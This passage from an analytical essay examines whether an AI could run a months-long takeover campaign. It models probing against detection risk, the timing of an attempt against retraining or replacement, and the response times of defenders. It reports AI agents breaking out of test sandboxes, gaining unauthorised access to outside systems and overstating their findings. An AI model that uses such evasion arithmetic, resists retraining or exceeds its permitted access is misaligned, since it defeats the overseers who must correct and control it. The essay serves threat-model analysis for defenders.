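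The planner often failed at distant goals even when its model was perfect. Alrasheed and colleagues showed this by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly. With a five-step lookahead, the planner using the simulator reached targets five steps away 92% of the time, but targets twenty steps away only 41% of the time. With the learned model, it reached the twenty-step targets 40% of the time. Making the learned model 81 times larger improved its predictions but didn't extend the distance over which it could guide the planner.

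A planner that looks only a short way ahead has to judge its options by whether they bring it closer to the target, but good routes sometimes lead away from the target. Feedback corrects the state but doesn't supply such a route. The arm may have to move its gripper round an object before it can grasp it. A navigator who always steers towards the harbour may sail into the bay on the wrong side of the headland, even though each bearing shows the harbour getting closer.

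The theory has the same gap. For complicated systems, Lin and colleagues have to assume that each short plan has a target near the best course, and they acknowledge that this assumption is hard to satisfy because the best course is generally unknown. In the robot experiments, the expert supplied the subgoals, and Alrasheed and colleagues call getting them without an expert an open problem.

An AI attempting a takeover would have no expert to copy for the whole campaign, though it could borrow from human experience with parts of it. An AI that reasons in language can also propose intermediate goals for itself, which these planners cannot do. A further experiment by Alrasheed and colleagues suggests how much borrowed experience might help. They had a robot policy that had learned from demonstrations propose eight courses of action at each step, and the world model picked among them. Success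 rose from 65% to 77% on the main tasks, and from 25% to 49% on close variants of tasks that the policy had learned. On tasks with new objects or movements, it rose only from 2.5% to 6%, since picking the best proposal helps little when all of them are bad.

When progress stalls, the agent may also misdiagnose the reason. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that in some cases an agent cannot tell from its failures, however many it records, whether its world model misled it or it made bad decisions with a good model. The answer depends on what would have happened if it had taken actions it never tried. They also showed that a tiny error in a model can reverse the choice between two nearly equal options, while a large error about something irrelevant changes nothing. A navigator stuck in the wrong bay might therefore spend weeks improving a chart that was already good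 enough. Deliberately trying something different could reveal the cause, but in a campaign each trial takes time and may attract attention.

### Strategy in a world nobody can forecast

If a campaign needs a plan as well as corrections, it matters how much better than humans an AI could be at finding one. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that an AI would have only a small advantage over humans in long-term strategy. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields and, for the sake of argument, that someone could build an AI with long-term goals.

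Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the world is chaotic, in the loose sense that small differences now lead to large differences later. Over short periods, a better forecaster with more data easily beats a worse one. Over longer periods, everyone's forecasts get worse, and beyond some point the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, as happens with the weather. A strategy that depends on a long tree of moves and countermoves, which they call "three-dimensional chess", may work on a chessboard but would soon go wrong in a world with so many unpredictable people.

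They support this with scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. The chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, and doctors about 1.2. They argue that if the skills these tests measure were the key to long-range leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. This is the weakest part of the argument, because companies choose executives for many reasons, and differences among humans may be poor evidence about a mind well outside the human range. A reader of the essay also objected that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so general arguments about the average strategy don't rule one out.

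Barak and Edelman also think people usually picture the wrong contest, because an AI with long-term goals would face humans with powerful AI tools of their own, built for short-term tasks whose results people can check. They compare a company run by an AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and they see little reason to expect the AI executive to win by much, if at all.

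The first half of this argument doesn't apply to the closed-loop campaign, because a chaotic system may still be controllable even though its long-run behavior can't be predicted. In the one-number example with *a* at 1.5, an uncertainty of 1% about the starting position grows to 58% in ten steps and to more than 3,000% in twenty, so nobody could forecast where the uncontrolled system would be. Yet a controller with a bad estimate of *a* holds the system close to zero, because it only has to look one step ahead. A campaign that relied on correction would need a rough route with legs short enough to predict, rather than an elaborate long-range plan.

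But anyone who replies this way has to concede the second half. If the AI's advantage is in correcting quickly over short horizons, it is in the same area where Barak and Edelman expect AI to be most useful to humans. People could use AI to notice that something was wrong, work out what and respond, and they could revise their response as often as the AI revised its plan. If a person had to approve every correction, their main handicap would be slowness. Barak and Edelman mention a discouraging precedent in a footnote. Teams of humans and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer added anything.

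On the other hand, the defenders may have the easier control problem. Feedback with a crude model works best at holding a system near a known state, and people defending their institutions already know roughly what state they want to keep. The AI has to reach a new state, under conditions where its model is likely to be least accurate. This helps the defenders only if they can see deviations and the AI tools that measure them aren't working for the other side.

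## What can be learned during the attempt and what must be learned before it

An AI heading into conditions that its world model describes badly would have to improve the model on the way. So far our navigator has used bearings only to correct the ship's position. The navigator could also use them to correct the chart, for instance by turning the wheel in part to see how the ship responds. *Probing* means acting partly to learn how the world responds, and the more an AI can learn by probing, the less it needs to rehearse beforehand.

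### Steering and testing with the same action

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this problem *dual control* in 1960. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), Feldbaum saw that the controller of an uncertain process has to direct it towards the objective while also disturbing it enough to learn how it works, so that later control is better.

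The two jobs conflict, and a small change to the one-number example shows how. Let the distance from the target now follow the rule

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) + *b* · *u*(*t*) + noise

where *b* is the effect of a push, which the controller does not know. Its estimate of *b* has mean *m* and variance *s*². Write *d* for *a* · *x*(*t*), the distance that would result without a push. Apart from the noise, the expected squared distance after a push *u* is

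(*d* + *m* · *u*)² + *s*² · *u*²

The second term grows with the size of the push, because a hard push with an unknown effect can miss by a lot. The total is smallest when *u* = −*m* · *d* / (*m*² + *s*²). If *m* and *s*² are both 1, that is half the push a controller certain of its estimate would use, a reduction control theorists call *caution*.

But a harder push also gives more information, because its effect is easier to distinguish from the noise. If the noise has variance *q*, a push of *u* reduces the variance of the estimate from *s*² to 1 / (1/*s*² + *u*²/*q*), so a push of zero leaves it unchanged.

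In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (1976), Bar-Shalom and Tse measured the conflict by simulating seven versions of a two-step problem. In one version, an outside force drove the system off target, and the starting estimate of *b* was zero, so a push seemed as likely to hurt as to help. Four of the five methods therefore did nothing at the first step, learned nothing, and did nothing at the second, for an average loss of 24.10. The fifth method took into account the value of what it would learn. It opened with a push of 2.40, which cuts the variance of the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.03, and its average loss was 18.70. The best possible opening push was smaller, at 1.67, and gave a loss of 17.60.

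In the other six versions, the probing method did slightly worse than one that was cautious and never probed on purpose. The cautious method was pushing anyway, for ordinary reasons, and it learned from the results by accident. With only two steps, extra knowledge also had little time to pay off. A campaign of many steps would produce plenty of accidental learning, so an AI would need deliberate tests mainly where it was so unsure that it would otherwise leave something alone. (Bar-Shalom and Tse reserve the term "closed-loop" for controllers that plan around what they expect to learn. By that stricter standard, a navigator who merely takes bearings is using feedback but not closed-loop control.)

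Accidental learning can slow or stop when things are going well. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes that in one standard class of problems, a near-optimal controller doesn't generate enough information to find the optimal one. Similarly, a crew holding a steady course learns little about how the ship responds to the wheel. The paper also notes that computing the ideal balance between steering and testing is intractable in general, so a superintelligent agent would probably have to approximate it too.

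Probing, or acting partly to get better information, is useless if the AI's observations will be equally precise whatever it does. If some actions would lead to more precise observations, taking them might be worth the delay.

At the other extreme, an agent may not even know the direction of its effect. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) considers an unstable system in which it is unknown whether the controller's push moves the system left or right. No fixed rule that pushes in proportion to the system's distance from its target can stabilise every such system. Rantzer's controller adds a random element to its pushes until it has enough data. In a simulated run, it did nothing for three steps because exploring was not yet worthwhile. It then randomised a single push, quickly learned the unknown values and returned to ordinary control.

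Rantzer also points out that a controller can't study the effect of its own input without using that input. An AI could read everything people have written about how governments and companies behave, but it would still have to act to find out how they respond to it. In these models, a bad probe only reduces performance somewhat, while in a campaign it might also make people wary.

### An information budget

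Suppose a campaign gets one yes-or-no result a week for six months, which makes 26 results. If the AI is estimating a success rate that is really about 50%, the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 26) ≈ 0.10

After 13 successes in 26 tries, the AI would know that the rate was probably somewhere between 30% and 70%.

That is enough to settle some decisions. Suppose the AI tries each of two approaches 13 times and then adopts whichever did better. If their true success rates are 50% and 80%, it will pick the better one about 95% of the time. If the rates are 50% and 60%, it will do so only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Telling 50% from 60% by the usual statistical standards takes nearly 400 tries of each approach, or about 15 years of weekly results. However, choosing the worse approach does less damage when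 the two are this similar.

Rare dangers are much harder to measure. If every week carried a 5% risk of a fatal failure, about a quarter of campaigns would still survive 26 weeks, with the same record as a campaign that faced no risk. Surviving that long rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 11% a week. The AI also can't wait for a fatal failure to improve the estimate, because that failure would end the attempt.

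We can also count how many possibilities the results can tell apart. If every answer is reliable and every question splits the remaining possibilities in half, 26 answers can single out one possibility among 67 million. If a random fifth of the answers are wrong, 26 answers can single out one among only about 150. In both cases, the AI can find the right possibility only if its initial world model included it. If the model left it out, the AI may attribute unexpected results to the wrong cause for the whole attempt.

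Faster or parallel results stretch the budget. The table shows the standard error for a true success rate of 50%.

| Results over 26 weeks | Number of results | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One a week | 26 | 0.10 |
| One a day | 182 | 0.04 |
| Twenty a week, independent of each other | 520 | 0.02 |
| Twenty a week, with a correlation of 0.2 within each week | 520, worth about 108 | 0.05 |
| One an hour | 4,368 | 0.008 |

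Halving the error in an estimate takes four times as many results. Parallel results are less informative if they share a cause, as when twenty people have all read the same news. They also arrive together, so one answer can't be used to choose the next question. A navigator looking for the point where a channel becomes deep enough can halve the remaining stretch with each sounding, and after twenty soundings will have located it to one part in a million. Twenty boats taking one sounding each at the same moment can only narrow it down to one of 21 sections of the channel.

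All of these figures are optimistic because they assume that every result is used to answer a single question. A campaign of 20 stages with one result a week would get little more than one result per stage. Detailed results would help, since a report of what went wrong contains far more information than a yes or no, but the AI would have to know how to interpret it.

### Reading on the job

Barak and Edelman give a different reason to doubt that an AI would learn much on the job. They estimate that an average worker reads or hears about ten pages a day, or about 2 million tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) a year. A future AI would probably train on about a trillion tokens. They equate that to 5 million years of a worker's reading, although their own figures give 500,000. They accept that an AI will learn some things on the job, but they expect many of its fundamental capabilities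 to be fixed during training.

Even if an AI read as much every day as a worker reads in a year, the text it read during a six-month campaign would equal only about 1/2,700 of its training data.

A better reply is that language models are capable of *in-context learning*. A model can pick up a new rule or fact from the text in front of it and use it at once, without any change to its weights, the numbers adjusted in training. It needs little text because it is only filling gaps in what it already knows. Similarly, a chess player can learn a variant with one changed rule from a single sentence because they have spent years playing ordinary chess. Most of the trillion tokens are also irrelevant to any one campaign, whereas the few million that arrive during it are mostly relevant.

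Much of Barak and Edelman's point still holds after this reply. A small amount of reading would be enough if the campaign depended on details that the AI could fit into what it already understood. But if the AI lacked a concept or a skill altogether, they are probably right that it would have needed to learn it before the attempt.

### What practice gives an agent

The other parts of rehearsal depend most on the starting model, because an agent can use feedback only to choose among explanations it is able to consider. Rehearsal also supplies practised skills. An agent may know that a manoeuvre is needed without being able to perform it, and it can't learn a skill that takes thousands of repetitions within a budget of 26.

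How much the agent can learn about a rare event depends on how often the event occurs. An event with a 1% chance of occurring each week has a 23% chance of occurring at least once in a 26-week campaign. In 10,000 practice weeks it would occur about 100 times, and the agent could try a different response each time.

Practice is also the only time an agent can learn from its own fatal failures. Barak and Edelman say that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, did so well partly because a player can try a move in a game, see what follows and return to the same position, which is impossible in the real world. They add that rehearsing a long task from start to finish is hard even when resetting is easy, because the chance of reaching any informative result shrinks exponentially with the task's length. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6%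 of runs get through 100 steps.

Finally, practice can supply the ability to adapt, which complicates the idea that learning during a campaign could replace learning before it.

### Learning how to learn

*Meta-learning* means training a system on many varied tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. OpenAI demonstrated this in 2019 with a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. A standard solving program chose which face to turn, and a neural network trained entirely in simulation controlled the fingers. The simulator kept changing details such as the cube's size and the fingers' friction, over a wider range as the network improved.

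The network had a short-term memory, but its weights no longer changed after training. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through a simulated run, the network made its next moves more slowly and then sped up again. It had apparently been using the memory to work out what sort of hand and cube it was controlling. So it learned within the episode, but training it to adapt within minutes took something like 13,000 years of simulated experience. The physical hand solved 60% of cubes that needed 15 turns and 20% of those with the hardest scrambles, which needed 26.

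In 2023, DeepMind took the idea further with AdA (Adaptive Agent), which it trained on a huge collection of simulated three-dimensional worlds whose rules the agent often had to discover by experiment. AdA had several tries at each task and kept its memory between them. On new tasks it improved within a few tries, about as quickly as human players did. But the world reset between tries, so the later scores measure repeated play, whereas a takeover campaign would have only the equivalent of AdA's first try.

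More recent work applies meta-learning to agents built on language models. *Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such systems, LaMer and MR-Search, whose training rewards useful exploration and useful reflection after each attempt. The paper's own system, ReTRAIL, learns to abandon an unpromising course of action, rewind the environment to an earlier state, and keep a note on what went wrong.

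On the puzzle game Minesweeper, ReTRAIL succeeded 58.8% of the time when it could not rewind, 63.5% when it could rewind within a single attempt, and 95.3% with up to three attempts. The strongest competing method reached 70.8% with three attempts. For a model without this training, three attempts raised success only from 3.5% to 5.2%, and the ability to rewind within one attempt slightly lowered it. This suggests that a model needs practice to make use of its failures, though the untrained model was so weak that the comparison isn't quite fair.

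Minesweeper also overstates the benefit of rewinding. Clicking on a mine normally ends the game, but a player who can rewind learns where the mine is and can avoid it next time, provided the mines stay in place. An AI can't rewind a takeover attempt, so the relevant figure is closer to 58.8% than to 95.3%.

### One life

*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma, Levine and Finn, 2022) introduced *single-life reinforcement learning*, in which an agent must learn without resets. The agent receives data from earlier, related experience, then has one uninterrupted episode to finish a task under changed conditions, with nobody to step in. In one test, a simulated running animal met hurdles that were not in its earlier data.

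Standard learning algorithms did poorly. Chen and colleagues thought this was because the agents had trouble recovering once they strayed into unfamiliar states. Their method rewarded the agent for returning to states that resembled its earlier experience, especially those from which success had been likely. Methods of this kind were 20% to 60% more successful.

This is about as close as reinforcement learning has come to the structure of a campaign, and the results give only mixed support to the idea that an AI could do without rehearsal. The agents recovered within a single episode from situations they had never met, but they did so by heading back towards what they knew. This works well for a runner that has hit a hurdle, because there is familiar ground beyond the hurdle as well as behind it. In a takeover, the goal itself is unfamiliar, so heading towards the familiar could just as easily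 lead the AI away from it.

### Unfamiliar games

Unlike these earlier systems, current language models can work out the rules of a small unfamiliar world by reasoning about it. The best-known test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based video games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to discover how the game works and what counts as winning.

The scoring in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) suits the question of learning during an attempt because it counts every action a player takes on first exposure to a game, including exploration. For each level, it divides a human baseline by the player's total and squares the result. A player that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1% on that level, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By the launch in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games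 without instructions, while every leading model scored below 1%.

By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's new model under the standard test conditions and 99.9% when the model could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of the state and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. (The finer efficiency figures deserve some caution, because ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.)

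The newest scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The table puts them beside the September result.

| Model | Standard conditions | Keeping its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score under standard conditions, at 81.2%.

These results are strong evidence that an AI can start with almost no model of a small world and build a good one in a single run, with few wasted actions, which was reasonable to doubt a year ago. The results make it more plausible that an AI would replan well after a surprise.

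They also show how much learning during an episode depends on memory. Even under the standard conditions, a model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, but notes leave out a lot. OpenAI ran into this problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game where no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Its overall score was 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI measured that score on public games, so it isn't strictly comparable with the official 7.8%.

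A months-long campaign would strain this kind of memory far more than a puzzle does. Summaries keep what seems important at the time, but a detail that looked trivial in the first month might explain a failure in the fifth. Searchable records may help. Faisal reports that the winning entry in this year's ARC Prize paper competition lets a model use code to search a complete history of what it saw and did.

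Some of what looks like learning during the episode may come from earlier training. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training on similar puzzles could explain part of its gain, although there is no evidence that Anthropic trained on the actual games. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making its first move, so it can't have learned them from feedback. When another game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

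Practice on one specific game transfers even less. In tests with Duke University, the older Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with hand-built software, and 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same software. That is the largest measured gap between prepared and first-attempt play in these games, though people did most of the preparation.

The low early scores may also have understated what models could do. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment that recreated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.37% on the original benchmark, cleared every level of all five. The text versions were not exact copies, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, but much of the difficulty evidently came from seeing the game rather than discovering its rules.

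The larger reservation is about the games themselves. Each has a small set of rules that stay the same while the player works them out, and its designers made sure that people could solve it. The player can take as long as it needs between moves. It can also restart a level it loses, so a failure uses up some actions but doesn't end the run. The scores therefore support the claim that an AI can learn quickly from recoverable failures when the rules are fixed and nothing changes between its moves. They don't measure how well it learns when one mistake ends the run, or when it has to learn about a few thousand people who talk to each other.

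### Second-hand rehearsal

An AI that could not rehearse a takeover might still rehearse something similar, most obviously in simulation. Simulation can be a very good substitute when the simulator is exact, as it was for AlphaZero, whose practice games followed the same rules as its real ones. Even a simulator built only from the AI's own beliefs can be useful, because it may reveal consequences of those beliefs that the AI had not worked out.

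A simulation built from wrong beliefs can't reveal that they are wrong. If a navigator builds a simulator from a chart that omits a current, every practice crossing will go smoothly. To train a robot hand, OpenAI varied every simulated property it was unsure of, so that the real hand would look like one more variation. Engineers can list most of the uncertain quantities for a physical object and guess a range for each, but nobody has such a list for how a society responds to something it has never faced. An AI could vary its assumptions about people widely and still leave out the reaction that mattered. If it played the people itself, its misunderstandings of real humans would carry over to the simulated ones.

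Practicing component skills avoids this problem because the AI sees real results. An AI that does ordinary work for people improves at many skills that any large project needs, such as writing software or coordinating other agents, and it can fail at these tasks safely.

Practicing each part of a campaign separately doesn't show how the parts affect each other. A campaign with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts. If each part works perfectly by itself, but each pair has a 1% chance of interfering in some unforeseen way, the chance that no pair interferes is about 15%. The AI could recover from most such interference, and feedback is well suited to dealing with it, but the AI would encounter it for the first time during the campaign. Practicing the parts separately also teaches the AI little about timing, or about doing familiar work while someone is trying to stop it.

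The written record is the broadest substitute for first-hand experience. In training, a language model learns about an enormous number of other people's attempts, including many that ended badly. An AI can therefore know something about fatal failures that it could never safely learn by trying, much as later expeditions could learn from earlier ones.

However, the written record has gaps that matter here. When a ship sinks, its logbook is usually lost too. Historians write a great deal about lost wars and failed companies, but small failures that embarrassed someone or went unnoticed are mostly unrecorded, and much practical skill is never written down.

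The record also describes what happened to the people who chose to act, which can mislead anyone who copies them. For example, a pilot's handbook might show that ships run aground less often on the northern passage than on the southern one. That could be because the northern passage is safer, or because it is so dangerous that only the best pilots attempt it. Reading more copies of the handbook won't settle which, but attempting the passage once might, at the risk of losing the ship. The record contains only analogies and fiction about how people would respond to an AI takeover.

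Combining these substitutes helps less than it might seem, because a simulation built from the written record has the same gaps as the record. Only component practice produces new results. It is also the easiest substitute for people to watch, since most of it would happen during work they had asked the AI to do.

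## Opponents who learn from the same events

The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay the same while the player works them out, and reefs stay where they are when a navigator takes soundings, but people react to being tested. If the ship is approaching a harbour whose garrison wants to keep it out, and the garrison sees a boat taking soundings in one channel, it learns where the crew may be planning to enter.

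The controller in the one-number example worked despite a bad estimate of *a* because *a* stayed the same. In a contest, the other side can change *a* after seeing the controller push. Defenders who notice a probe may close the route it tested, so what the AI just learned is no longer true. They may also look for related activity, which puts earlier successful steps at risk, or shut the system down.

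The AI learns more from the same event than the defenders do, because it knows that it was running a test and what the test was for, while they see one oddity among thousands, most of them faults or ordinary users. But defenders can also learn from each other's incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents its staff then found in their own records, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The staff had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the earliest incident dated from April, according to Willison (2026).

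### The price of a probe

A small invented model shows what this does to a campaign. The AI makes *n* probes and then one final move. With no probes, the final move has a 10% chance of success. Each probe closes a tenth of the remaining gap between that chance and a ceiling of 90%. Each probe also has a chance *h* of being detected, and detection ends the campaign. The overall chance of success is

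(0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ) × (1 − *h*)ⁿ

Each probe raises the chance that the final move would work, but lowers the chance that the AI gets to make it.

| Probes | Final move succeeds, if the AI gets that far | Overall success, *h* = 2% | Overall success, *h* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 16% |
| 5 | 43% | 39% | 25% |
| 10 | 62% | 51% | 22% |
| 16 | 75% | 54% | 14% |
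| 30 | 87% | 47% | 4% |

At a 2% risk of detection, the best plan uses about 16 probes and succeeds 54% of the time. At 10%, it uses five or six and succeeds 25% of the time.

Another probe is worth making as long as it raises the chance of success by a larger factor than the risk of detection lowers it. The first probe nearly doubles the chance, so it is worth making unless the risk of detection is above 44%. The seventeenth raises the chance only from 75.2% to 76.7%, which isn't quite enough to justify a 2% risk of detection.

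Better detection therefore helps the defenders in two ways. When *h* rises from 2% to 10%, the AI cuts its probes from 16 to five, and the defenders catch 41% of campaigns instead of 28%. In the campaigns they miss, the AI has also learned less from its probes, so its final move has a 43% chance of success instead of 75%.

### Closed routes, slow responses and wrong guesses

The model assumes that defenders who detect a probe recognise it at once and end the AI's whole campaign. If they only close the route, the AI has to start again on another one, so detection delays the campaign but doesn't end it. To get 16 undetected probes in a row, the AI needs 19 probes on average if *h* is 2% and 44 if *h* is 10%, and its final move succeeds 75% of the time in both cases. At one probe a week, 44 probes take ten months. The defenders would probably become more watchful after each incident, so 44 is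 likely too low.

The AI's knowledge can also go out of date even if nobody detects anything, because organisations change their staff, software and rules for unrelated reasons. If such changes undid 5% of the AI's accumulated gains after each probe, the chance of the final move succeeding could never exceed 62%. With *h* at 2%, the best plan would then use 13 probes and succeed 43% of the time.

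Slow institutions help the AI. Suppose detection ends the campaign, but only after a delay in which the AI could make five more probes. Any detection among the last five probes then comes too late. The AI's best chance rises from 54% to 60% if *h* is 2%, and from 25% to 43% if *h* is 10%. Delay hurts the defenders most when they are good at detecting, because more detections then come too late.

Defenders may also misread what they see. If they dismiss as faults half of the probes they detect, an *h* of 10% is effectively 5%, and the AI's best chance rises from 25% to 37%. Defenders can also see a threat where there is none. In one tabletop game about advanced AI, an American AI had safe goals, but its player kept announcing that it was holding back its abilities. The other players didn't know its goals and assumed they were unsafe. An AI whose plans depended on people staying calm could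 fail because they panicked over something unrelated.

The model is also too favorable to the AI because it assumes that the AI always learns the truth from a probe that nobody punishes. Defenders might notice the probe and say nothing while they investigate further. The AI would then believe that the route was open and that nobody had noticed the probe.

### How long an AI could afford to wait

More learning takes more time, and time carries risks even for an AI that does nothing suspicious. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum considered an AI that is still in training, has a goal its developers did not intend and is waiting for a better chance to seize power. Further training might replace that goal. The developers might also abandon the model because they had a better one, or because the board had fired the chief executive. Either could mean that the AI never got to try to seize power.

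The size of the risk from training is uncertain. An AI that behaved well in training only to score well might keep its goal, because the goal would no longer affect its scores and training would not systematically change it. But training would not protect the goal either, and could alter it by accident. The AI might also accept a small change in its goal in return for greater ability. After several small changes, it might no longer have the goal it was originally waiting to pursue.

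The essay suggests that the AI would choose when to act by weighing how fast its goal was decaying against how fast its chance of success was improving. If waiting is risky enough, the first serious attempt could come from a system that is still below human level at many tasks and makes many of the mistakes that language models make now. This would help defenders, because precautions that a stronger AI would have foreseen might work against this one.

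Suppose the AI in the probe model probes once a week with a 2% risk of detection each time (*h*), and there is also a 3% chance each week that its developers replace or retrain it. Each probe then has about a 5% chance of being the last. The best number of probes falls from 16 to ten, and the chance of success from 54% to 37%. Going more slowly doesn't necessarily help. If the AI probed once a fortnight, and this halved the risk of detection per probe, each probe would still carry two weeks' risk of replacement or retraining, and the AI's best chance of success would drop to 31%.

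Companies that replace their models often, even if only for commercial reasons, have some protection against slow campaigns. But frequent replacement also gives an AI a reason to act early, so it might lead to more attempts, each less likely to succeed. An AI that expects its successor to want the same things also loses less by being replaced.

A rival AI adds to the pressure, because if it takes control first, there may be nothing left to take, and if it tries and fails, humans will be more alert.

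An AI also has to want to attempt a takeover. Carlsmith's framework for when AIs would seek power lists several conditions that an AI would have to meet before an attempt made sense for it. It must be able to carry out a long plan, which people often fail to do even with simple plans such as going to the gym every day. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead. An AI that only wants to deliver coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes longer. A campaign of several months is demanding in both respects.

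Finally, the AI's incentives have to favour the attempt. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Without this assumption, the AI's decision depends on how bad it considers a failed attempt, how much it prefers a takeover to its best peaceful option, and whether it objects to what it would have to do to succeed.

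Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, its best peaceful option at 40 and a failed attempt at 0. Trying makes sense only if its chance of success is above 40%, so it would go ahead with the 54% plan but not the 25% plan. If it valued failure at −50, it would need a chance above 60% and would reject both plans.

Readers of the Forum essay disagreed about whether an AI would reason so carefully. One expected that any system with more than about a 5% chance of taking over permanently would behave quite rationally. Another replied that an AI could be good at modelling the world but bad at handling questions about its own future goals, since its development may not have selected for that skill, so some AIs would attack too early and others would wait too long. A third thought overconfidence alone made premature attacks extremely likely. One reader objected to the whole framing, arguing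 that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined has other ways to pursue its goals and would probably consider them before a takeover it expected to fail. The essay's author largely agreed, conceding that in the usual story the AI attempts a takeover because it is very likely to succeed.

### A thousand plans at once

An AI might avoid some of these trade-offs by not relying on one plan. In an online discussion about what a takeover would look like, one commenter, who admitted to not playing chess, said that chess programs are recognisable by how quickly they change plans. Human players have a couple of attacks in mind and stick with them, but a program's next move may serve a completely different aim. The commenter thought a takeover would be similar, because humans need a simple strategy that everyone can coordinate around, such as landing an army in northern France, while even a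 fairly weak AI has far more working memory and might pursue a thousand plans at once.

The reply was that this assumes planning is especially easy for AI agents built on language models, when medium-term planning and recovering when plans go wrong were particular weaknesses of theirs. The first AIs capable of endangering humanity might therefore plan less than a human would. Another commenter accepted this for weak AIs but expected a strong one to pursue separate plans in different places. In this commenter's view, most of these plans would not interfere with each other, and the AI would sometimes sacrifice one to help another.

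The chess comparison leaves out the difficulty of switching plans. A chess program can change plans between moves because its pieces go wherever it puts them. People and organisations that have been working towards one aim need time and a reason to work towards another, and much of what the AI had learned about the old plan would be useless for the new one.

Having several plans also helps less if the others don't survive when defenders find one. In the probe model with *h* at 10%, suppose the AI prepares two routes and makes five probes on each. If detection on one route doesn't affect the other, and success on either is enough, the AI's chance of success rises from 25% with one route to 44%. If detection on either route ends both, its chance is 23%, lower than with one route. Making only two probes on each route would raise that to just 29%. Having many plans therefore helps the AI much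 more against defenders who treat each incident as isolated than against defenders who look for related activity.

Even these figures depend on the final moves succeeding or failing independently, which they won't if all the plans rest on the same mistaken belief.

### How fast defenders have been

No AI is known to have attempted a takeover, so the evidence about defenders comes from smaller events. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations, working on several in parallel, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while humans chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

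Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. Staff spent ten days working out how far the operation extended, banning accounts as they identified them, notifying affected organisations and coordinating with the authorities. Afterwards they broadened their detection to cover the new pattern, so anyone repeating the operation would face better-prepared defenders. Anthropic published its account in November.

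The ten days cover the response, which was quick, but not the time to detection. Anthropic gave no starting date, so outsiders can't tell how long the group had been at work. The defenders also had an advantage because the AI was running on their own service. And the AI needed human help to correct its course. It often overstated its findings, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, and the human operators had to check its claims. An AI running a campaign alone would have to catch such errors itself or plan around false results.

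OpenAI was much slower to understand what its own agents were doing in 2026. The agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity test, not to seize power, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but those in charge of the response in July did not realise how significant the activity was. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided to let the test continue.

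In early July, OpenAI's security team closed one route the agents had been using and rebuilt the affected system, but by 8 July the agents had regained internet access another way. The main intrusion at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate, and by 20 July it knew its own agents were responsible.

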